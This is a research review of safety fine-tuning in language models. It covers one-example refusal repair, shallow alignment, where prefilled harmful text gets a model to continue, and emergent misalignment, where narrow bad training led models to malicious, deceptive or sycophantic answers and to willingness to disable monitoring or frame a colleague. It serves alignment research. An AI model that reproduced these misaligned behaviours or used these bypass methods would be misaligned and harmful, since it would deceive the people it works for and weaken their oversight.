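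Researchers would need to measure comprehension on the test requests themselves, because a good exam score in Swahili doesn't guarantee that the model understood a particular question about forging documents. They could ask the model to pick the correct English paraphrase of each request, ask separately whether the request is dangerous, and then check whether it refuses. If the model labels a request as dangerous but still helps with it, poor comprehension doesn't explain the failure.

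Native speakers should write or check the requests, pair each with a similar harmless one, and sort the answers into harmful, safe and irrelevant. Researchers would need about 600 requests per language, eight times as many as in the Llama 3.1 test, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between harmful-response rates of 2 and 5 percent.

If the hypothesis is right, harmful answers should first become more common as the copies learn more Swahili, and then rarer. If they become rarer from the start, models probably learn to recognize danger as early as they learn to answer. If the harmful share of relevant answers stays the same as the copies learn more Swahili, something other than comprehension is limiting the transfer.

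## How few safety examples are enough

If a model already has most of what it needs to behave safely, a little training may be enough to bring that behavior out. In the most extreme result, fine-tuning on one question with a refusal took a model from answering nearly all the harmful requests in a test set to refusing all of them. But the same model had refused almost all of those requests before other training undid its safety, so the example may have taught it very little.

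### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment, by which they meant post-training in general, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

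"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human raters judged the model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious, and each was paired with a response that fully or partly refused and explained why. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

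Zhou and colleagues did not report results for a model trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much those examples helped. Later evidence suggests they helped little. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on the LIMA data. The harmful-response rate rose from 66 to 84 percent in the 7B model and from 80 to 82 percent in the 13B model. Learning to follow instructions apparently made the smaller model more likely to follow harmful ones.

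LIMA's high ratings may also overstate what 1,000 examples can do. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared how a model answered mathematics questions after training on 1,000 LIMA examples and after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. The mathematics-trained model answered many more questions correctly, but an AI judge still preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers. Evidently, wrong answers can still win such comparisons because of their style.

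### A few hundred examples, and what they cost

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, which were harmful instructions mostly paired with refusals. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The model's general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

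With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The phrasing of the examples also mattered. Training on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, protected less well against harmful instructions, such as a request to write a guide to breaking into one.

Later work confirms that a few thousand safety examples can make a model refuse most harmful requests without causing so much over-refusal. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model on ordinary instructions only, then fine-tuned copies of it on different safety datasets. The table shows results averaged over six tests of harmful requests and five tests of harmless requests that look harmful.

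| Safety data | Examples | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected harmful requests | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless lookalikes | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Random sample of TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| All of TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |

TRIDENT-Edge is an existing set of harmful requests with safe responses. Training on all of it instead of about an eighth barely changed how often the model gave harmful answers or refused harmless requests. Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless lookalikes halved over-refusal but led to about two more harmful answers per hundred requests.

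The choice of harmful requests mattered too, especially for jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get around safeguards. After training on 1,200 randomly chosen harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers to 3.5 percent of the plain requests on one benchmark and 19.7 percent of the jailbreaks. Li and colleagues then chose 1,200 requests that, for their length, activated as many different safety-related features inside a Llama model as possible. Training on these instead lowered the rates to 2.2 and 10.0 percent. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as a full set of 40,000 did.

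Small datasets aren't always enough. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that the best safety results required at least 60,000 ordinary safety examples, although about 13,000 well-chosen ones, used with a modified form of DPO, came close. Training on explicitly harmful requests at first also made the model safer on implicitly harmful ones, but with more examples, only safety on explicit requests kept improving. So a small dataset may be enough for blunt requests but leave the model unsafe on subtler ones, as happened with LIMA.

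### One example after harmful fine-tuning

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, studied how much training it takes to repair a chat model after fine-tuning has damaged its safety. They fine-tuned several models on harmful requests with harmful answers, then on a single safety example. In the example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines and recommends following security guidelines. They trained on this example for ten epochs, or passes through the data, so the repair took only about ten small updates to the model.

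The table shows harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Then one safety example | After 1,000 harmful examples | Then one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

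Each model returned to slightly below its starting level. Mistral, which was not very safe originally, was still not very safe after the repair. GPT-4.1 went from 96.4 percent back to 0, but with ten examples, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer.

The repair worked even when the harmful data included the same question about security checks, paired with a harmful answer. The repair also left other new skills intact. When the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into training on database queries, Llama scored 97.3 on the queries before the repair and 97.1 after it.

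To pick the example, Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests and had Llama 2 write the refusals. They then searched for the example that would best restore the original behavior on harmful requests without disturbing the new skill. In simplified form, they minimized

D_KL(π_original ‖ π_repaired) on harmful requests + D_KL(π_tuned ‖ π_repaired) on ordinary tasks

where π_tuned is the model after the damaging fine-tuning. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every next word the same probability and grows as their predictions differ. The search therefore used the original safe model as a guide.

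Searching carefully for the best safety example made little difference. Harmful fine-tuning had raised Llama 2 7B's harmful-response rate to 95.2 percent. Training on a single refusal to explain counterfeiting lowered it to 0.6 percent, and even the least effective example tested, a refusal to write ransomware, lowered it to 16.4 percent. Three examples that weren't about a particular kind of crime worked best, with rates of 0 to 0.3 percent.

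One result is especially hard to explain as the model learning about harm. The safety example paired a request to "tell me something bad" with a reply that the assistant didn't understand the question. This reply doesn't mention harm or clearly refuse, yet training on it brought both Llama models to 0 percent and Mistral to 19.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the refusal matters more than its wording, but this reply had hardly any meaning to learn from. It seems more likely that almost any example of not complying can bring back refusals the model had already learned.

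The experiments also don't show how well the repaired models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The tests of usefulness covered database queries, mathematics, dialogue summaries, general knowledge and conversation. None focused on harmless requests that look harmful, where Bianchi and colleagues' model had failed. Since the repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals, they may also refuse more harmless requests.

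### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's weights. For a single weight matrix, the gradient g is itself a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts:

g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part changes the weights in one direction, and its singular value σ gives the size of that change. The researchers computed how much of the total the k largest parts account for:

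share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σ²)

The safety gradient was low-rank, meaning that a few directions described most of it. A matrix in these models has thousands of possible directions, but the top 20 accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the gradient, depending on the model.

The researchers also compared the gradient from one general safety example with the average gradient from all 256. The main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. On this account, one example is enough because training on nearly any refusal moves the weights in the same direction, roughly opposite to that of harmful training. To check this, they changed the damaged models' weights directly along the top 20 directions, which restored refusals to about their original level.

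That direct change is good evidence that a simple update can repair these models. The low rank by itself is less informative, because a weight matrix's gradient can't have more independent directions than the training text has tokens (words and word fragments). Any short example therefore gives a gradient of fairly low rank, whatever its topic. The 256 refusals also came from one model and used similar phrases, so the overlap may come from shared wording rather than a shared concept of harm.

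Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps needed depends on how many directions matter and not on the size of the model. In line with this, repairs of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all took at most ten epochs. But the theorem only covers how fast the training error falls, not whether a model that has learned to refuse one request will refuse others.

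### Restoring safety is easier than installing it

The one-example repair restored safety in models whose developers had already trained them to refuse. Li et al. and Bianchi et al. started with models that had little or no safety training, and used hundreds or thousands of examples to make them safer. The 13 safety examples in the LIMA data did not make Llama 2 safe. These studies used different models and tests, so we can't calculate how much easier it is to restore safety than to train it in the first place, but the gap is large.

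A more general result points the same way. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

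The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

The tests covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. A pretrained model could perform well, but reaching the highest scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. The tasks did not include safety, but the repair example fits the pattern. It is about 100 characters long, so nearly all the information needed to refuse 330 varied requests must already have been in the damaged model.

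*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a few safety examples during fine-tuning to keep the model from becoming less safe. With ten examples, the harmfulness score was 4.6 when the model learned to match all the next-word probabilities of an intact safe model, but 31.5 when it learned only to imitate the written refusals. Imitation needed at least 100 examples to do comparably well. The count of ten is therefore misleading, because the intact model supplied much of the information.

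Harmful fine-tuning probably suppresses refusals without erasing what produced them. That would also help explain why models with emergent misalignment often recover quickly. The simplest test would be to give Zhang and colleagues' example to a model that had learned to follow instructions but never to refuse. If its harmful-response rate also fell to zero, earlier safety training would not be the explanation.

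The one-example repair also makes it more likely that the English refusals in Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiments partly restored multilingual safety that Meta had already trained into the models.

### A concept of harm or a habit of refusing

A few examples may suffice because the model already has a rich concept of harm from pretraining and earlier safety training, and only needs to start acting on it. Or the examples may strengthen a shallow habit of opening with an apology when a request looks suspicious. Both explanations predict refusals across many kinds of harmful request, so HEx-PHI scores can't distinguish between them.

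Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found strong evidence for the shallow habit, in which safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. They took base models, which had received no safety training, started each response with a few words of refusal, and let the model continue. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful-response rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent in Gemma 7B. The models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could do well on standard tests just by making those first words more likely.

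The researchers then checked whether safety training had done this. They took harmful answers and compared the next-word predictions of the chat and base models at each position k:

D_KL(π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones, so once a harmful answer was past those first tokens, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

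Llama 2's chat model often failed to stop once a harmful answer had been started for it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give a harmful response 42 percent of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57 percent. A model that refuses because it recognizes harm should be able to stop partway through.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Human-written example refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer, and a model that always refuses at once during reinforcement learning never produces examples of stopping later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so the training signal comes mainly from the first few tokens.

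A model whose safety behavior is shallow can still represent an answer as harmful while writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart from a model's internal state as the answers got longer. The difference was much clearer when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measured the model's state there than when they measured it in the text of the answer.

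Bianchi and colleagues saw a similar split in their model trained without safety examples. It usually disagreed with hateful claims when asked for its opinion, but wrote arguments for them when instructed to. The model had some ability to identify objectionable claims, but that ability did not control how it responded to instructions.

Training only the final step of a model can also produce refusals. Chen and colleagues kept the internal layers of the Llama 2 base model fixed and trained only the final step, which converts its internal state into word probabilities, to match the chat model's predictions. The harmful-response rate fell to 0, the same as in the chat model, while the 7B model improved only about half as much as the chat model in mathematics. The training and test requests came from the same benchmark, which made the task easier. The base model may already have represented which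 requests were harmful, or the new final step may have relied on simple features of the benchmark's requests.

More telling tests would be ones that a model can't pass through a habit of apologizing, such as answering harmless requests that look harmful, recognizing implicit harm, or stopping partway through a harmful answer. Models trained on small sets of refusals generally do badly on these. Bianchi and colleagues' model failed on many harmless requests that looked harmful, and LIMA struggled when harmful intent was implicit. These results favor the view that such training teaches a shallow habit by default.

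Fairly modest additional training can make models less prone to over-refusal and less likely to continue a harmful answer that has been started for them, which is easier to explain if they already have a usable concept of harm. Li and colleagues halved over-refusal by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 256 harmful requests, half the time starting the answer with harmful text and then switching to a refusal. Afterward, supplying the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer got the model to comply only 4.5 percent of the time, down from 57 percent. The chat model already had extensive safety training, though, so this doesn't show that 256 examples would be enough for a base model.

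Newer training methods also affect more of the response, so shallowness depends partly on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), introducing the training examples in stages suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 almost three times as strongly as standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request and write a decision before answering. The trained and untrained models differed throughout the assessment but converged after the decision.

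The best explanation is probably a mixture of the two. Models seem to recognize a good deal of harm, but training on a small set of refusals connects this recognition to their behavior only loosely, and mostly at the start of a response. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is similarly cautious. It accepts that post-training can change refusals more easily than it changes knowledge and reasoning, but finds no proof that post-training affects only style.

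The way researchers score answers may make small datasets look more effective than they are. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that the superficial alignment hypothesis encouraged the belief that models could be made safe cheaply, using AI judges instead of human feedback. It also warns that these judges may rely on surface signs of safety, such as whether the model declined to answer. Such a judge would give a model that had only learned to apologize nearly the same score as one that could identify why a request was dangerous.

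## Narrow harmful fine-tuning and its quick reversal

In the one-example repairs, the damage matched the training data, since models trained on examples of answering harmful requests went on to answer more of them. The damage spreads much further in emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, begins to give malicious answers to questions about boredom or marriage.

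This failure also bears on whether safety training can generalize. If training a model on bad code changes its behavior everywhere, different kinds of good behavior may depend on one shared disposition, and strengthening it in one domain might improve behavior in others. If good behavior were instead many separate habits, training on bad code should damage only the coding habits.

### Insecure code and its controls

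Betley, Warncke and colleagues report the best-known experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), having first released their results in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each response contained only code with a security vulnerability, with no comment or warning. As expected, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80 percent of held-out tasks.

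The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. One answer suggested hiring a hitman to solve a marital problem. In a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50 percent.

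The 20 percent figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley's team picked the eight questions afterward because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough by itself, and Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the code mattered.

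In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the requested code from the second control gave misaligned answers when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. At least in that model, the harmless explanation had limited the misalignment to similar contexts rather than preventing it.

The third control, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code models did become broadly malicious, yet they typically still refused explicit harmful requests. So refusal seems to be at least partly separate from whatever the insecure code damaged. We therefore can't assume that evidence of a shared disposition from these experiments applies to the multilingual studies of refusal.

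The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions caused none. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code answers were wrong.

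Emergent misalignment doesn't require earlier safety training either. Wang and colleagues saw it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues saw it in a base model, but that model answered everything with code, so they had to embed their questions in the code of a web application. That made it hard to tell emergent misalignment from ordinary insecure code. If narrow bad data shifts a shared disposition, models may acquire at least part of that disposition in pretraining.

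### Correct examples from the same domain and from others

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment, a process known as realignment. They took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure coding examples and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, and the researchers attributed this to a single ambiguous case. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that 30 steps, or 120 examples, were enough to reach 0 percent.

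Correct health advice worked nearly as well. After 35 steps, 0.5 percent of the answers were misaligned, although the new examples had nothing to do with code. OpenAI took these results as evidence that alignment "also generalizes strongly".

In the paper, however, Wang and colleagues reported that on a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behavior became less common, but some did not return to their original levels within 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that examples from another domain mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while examples from the same domain do more to undo the original training.

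Later researchers tested many more pairings, which helps show whether the health result was a lucky one. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). Each dataset had a good and a bad response to every prompt. The researchers used the bad responses in each dataset to misalign a model, then tried to repair it with the good responses from each of the 12, for a total of 144 pairings. They tested the models on 240 prompts covering 29 topics.

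Most of the realignment datasets brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which dataset had caused it. The main results are for Qwen2.5-14B, and results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model support them. The experiment shows that realignment transfers broadly, but because each dataset contained 4,100 training prompts, it doesn't show that 120 examples are always enough.

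Misalignment spread less evenly than its repair did. It was usually strongest on the task used in training, so training on bad medical tutoring tended to affect sports tutoring more than medical critiques. If one disposition controlled behavior on every task, we might expect misalignment to spread as evenly as its repair. Askin and colleagues found a similar imbalance in another experiment, where models learned from a "teacher" model. An aligned teacher returned misaligned models almost to their original state, while a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment. They suggest that the models' extensive safety training before the experiment may have made good behavior easier to restore than bad behavior was to add.

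### Repair without good advice

Further training can reverse emergent misalignment even without examples of good conduct. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first misaligned GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular aesthetic preferences. They then trained separate copies of the misaligned model on 2,000 examples of one of four kinds: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, or a task of picking out the model's own summary of a news article from a pair.

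Four tests measured misalignment, covering truthfulness, open-ended questions, and willingness to disable monitoring or frame a colleague. With all four kinds of training, the average score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. In the summary task, the correct response was just the number 1 or 2, so it is hard to see how a model could learn from it not to frame a colleague.

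In two open models, the results depended more on the training data. Training on correct advice worked best in both, and training Qwen2.5-32B to pick out its own summaries helped it least. The content of the examples matters somewhat, but a model can recover a good deal without any examples of how to behave.

Tagade and colleagues argue that narrow bad training destabilizes a model's normal character rather than giving it a coherent evil one. When they asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different and often false answers. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, the dataset from the original experiment, was an important exception and still usually identified itself correctly. They also found partial evidence that training reversed misalignment to the extent that it restored lost abilities, so some of what looks like a return of good values may be recovered general competence.

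### Misalignment that standard tests miss

A misaligned model retrained on good data can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The models then answered the standard questions well. But when a system prompt told them to write the answer as a Python string, as if filling in a code template, they gave misaligned answers, even after 10,000 examples.

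Besides insecure code, those answers included the same kinds of malicious statements as in ordinary emergent misalignment, so the bad behavior was still broad in content but now depended on the context. The extra training often made misalignment less frequent in code-like contexts too.

Another of their experiments shows how narrow the context that triggers misaligned answers can be. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80 percent of them normal and 20 percent fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

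These results are a serious problem for the claim that realignment restores a single general disposition. A model with one such disposition should not behave well on the road and badly at sea. Wang and colleagues' repaired models may have had similar hidden problems, because the main test used ordinary questions without cues from the training data.

### The response-length critique

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned whether rapid realignment happens. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, to train Qwen2.5-14B in three phases. One sequence used risky, then safe, then risky answers, and the other used safe, then risky, then safe answers. During training, they regularly asked the model the eight questions from the original experiment, 50 times each.

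At first, realignment seemed fast and durable. About 40 safe examples greatly reduced the misalignment caused by the risky phase, and the model then stayed aligned even when retrained on the risky answers.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to be about as long as the risky ones, a second round of risky training misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They did not establish why length mattered. One possibility is that the safe phase involved more training, because longer answers contain more words to learn from.

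The results in the body of the paper indicate that this correction mainly removed the resistance to further bad training. Realignment still occurred, and Rao and colleagues describe the corrected model as going through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The abstract makes the broader claim that "apparent rapid realignment" largely disappeared, and *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) repeats that claim in its review of the field.

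Long answers also can't explain all the other reversals, because training on single-digit answers reversed misalignment in Tagade and colleagues' experiment. A change in length in either direction might still disrupt what a model learned from bad data, and researchers would need to match lengths in more experiments to rule this out. The critique needs replication too, because it is based on one 14-billion-parameter model and mainly on one dataset. Even so, it gives a good reason not to treat quick realignment as lasting protection.

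### The overtraining critique

Schreiber and Goldstein asked how common emergent misalignment is and whether developers can avoid it. They took 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, and trained one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code. Each version completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version did significantly worse than its secure one, which excludes damage that any fine-tuning on code might cause.

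Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both training runs. Three others were misaligned in one run. The researchers also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o.

In the affected models, misalignment usually appeared after most of the coding task had been learned. The researchers saved copies of each model during training, and the last copy with no significant misalignment had learned 93 percent of the task on average. In 5 of the 7 affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such copies, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

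In one DeepSeek run, misalignment appeared soon after the eighth training step, or about 1,000 examples. This weakens the contrast between the 6,000 examples used to cause the damage and the 120 used to repair it. 1,000 is still more than 120, but the models and tests were different, so the two numbers can't be used to measure how much easier repair is.

The title's suggestion that these models were overtrained and not really misaligned fits the code results much better than the medical ones. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models were misaligned, and early stopping never avoided this while keeping 90 percent of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that dangerous medical advice is closely related to test questions about safety and harm. Some of that misalignment is therefore closer to the training task than the word "emergent" suggests.

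Other evidence counts against overtraining as a general explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally increased as models learned the narrow data better. They tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but none gave clearly better behavior for the same amount of learning. Betley and colleagues also doubted that early stopping would work, based on their tests of a coding model.

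Early stopping may also leave hidden problems. A model with no statistically significant misalignment can still be slightly misaligned. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek model did no worse than the version trained on secure code.

### More than one kind of misalignment

A single misalignment rate can make emergent misalignment look more unified than it is. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EMERGE that scores eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 fine-tuned models. They tested each one only on questions outside the subject area of its training data.

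They measured the change in each behavior as

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of coherent answers that show the behavior. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer shows it. If deceptive answers rose from 60 to 80 percent, for example, the score would be 0.5, because the rate had moved half of the way to 100 percent. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

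| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B had similar averages, but sycophancy rose in Qwen3-8B and hardly changed in Gemma-3-4B. Gemma-4-31B became substantially more deceptive but otherwise changed little. If a single disposition governed all eight behaviors equally, the models would not have such different profiles.

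The behaviors aren't independent. The misalignment rate on the original eight questions accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the profiles and had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change. There seems to be a large common component, along with changes specific to each model and dataset. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the original questions across the eight models, but discrimination still rose by an average of 0.18.

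Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some differences between profiles may be due to chance in training. Some may also reflect lost ability, since Ministral-3-14B, which changed most, lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because its unusual architecture limited the effect of the fine-tuning method. The benchmark showed no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had found more misalignment in larger models.

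### One disposition or a shallow change

Two findings still look solid after these critiques. Training on narrow bad data can make many models behave badly on unrelated topics, although harmful advice does this more reliably than insecure code. Further training on different topics can remove most of the misalignment that shows up in answers to ordinary questions. There is much weaker evidence that this further training removes misalignment in every context or protects a model against later bad training.

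We would expect easy reversal if good behavior depended on one shared disposition. Training on bad code would weaken that disposition, and training on correct health advice would strengthen it again, so the data used to repair the model wouldn't need to match the data that caused the damage. OpenAI proposes a version of this explanation in which training shifts the model toward the persona that would produce the training examples.

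But reversal would also be easy if bad training only suppressed the earlier good behavior, as it probably did in the one-example repairs, and almost any further training could bring it back. This would explain why training GPT-4.1 to pick out its own summaries helped, and why training Llama on a reply about not understanding the question restored its refusals. If so, realignment shows that the damage was superficial, but gives little evidence about whether good behavior is unified.

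Repeating the experiment on Wang and colleagues' version of GPT-4o without refusal training could separate the explanations. Before any harmful fine-tuning, that model gave misaligned answers to 7 percent of the test questions, mostly because of a few specific faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. If correct car advice only restores what a model had before, the rate should return to about 7 percent. If it strengthens a general disposition, the rate should fall below that, and the model might stop suggesting suicide without training on any examples about suicide. Such an improvement would be emergent alignment, which realignment alone does not demonstrate.

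Both explanations could also be partly true. A model could have a fairly general disposition to behave well that a small amount of training can weaken or restore. The common component in the EMERGE profiles and the repeated cycles in Rao and colleagues' experiment both fit this idea. Developers could then easily repair accidental damage, but more bad data could undo the repair just as easily.

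## Good behavior trained in one domain and tested in others

To demonstrate emergent alignment, researchers have to train a model on a narrow kind of good behavior and show that its behavior then improves in other areas. Two studies from 2026 come closest to this. One trained a small model to refuse a single category of harmful requests. The other rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and caution, and one of its experiments did so only in conversations about health.

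### Refusing one category of harmful requests

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a base model from 2023, on ordinary instructions only. It then gave harmful answers to 92.1 percent of 240 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that covers chemical and biological threats, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and other harms. Because the model had no earlier safety training to restore, this experiment is more informative about transfer than the one-example repairs.

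The researchers then fine-tuned copies of this model on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary instructions and half harmful requests with safe answers. The harmful requests came from all the main categories for the broad copies, and from only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow copies. To keep one category completely out of each narrow dataset, the researchers had two AI judges check 700 harassment requests for chemical or biological content, and removed the two requests that were flagged. The judges also checked 700 requests about illegal acts for misinformation and found none.

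The safe answers came from constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites an answer according to a written list of principles, or constitution. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote four constitutions with ten articles each. Under the consequentialist one, the model should judge actions by their outcomes. The deontological one imposes strict duties and forbids using people merely as a means, whatever the benefits. Under the virtuous one, based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, the model should put its own excellence in reasoning first and evaluate instructions before following them. The subordinate one adapts Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", so humans set the goals and the model carries them out.

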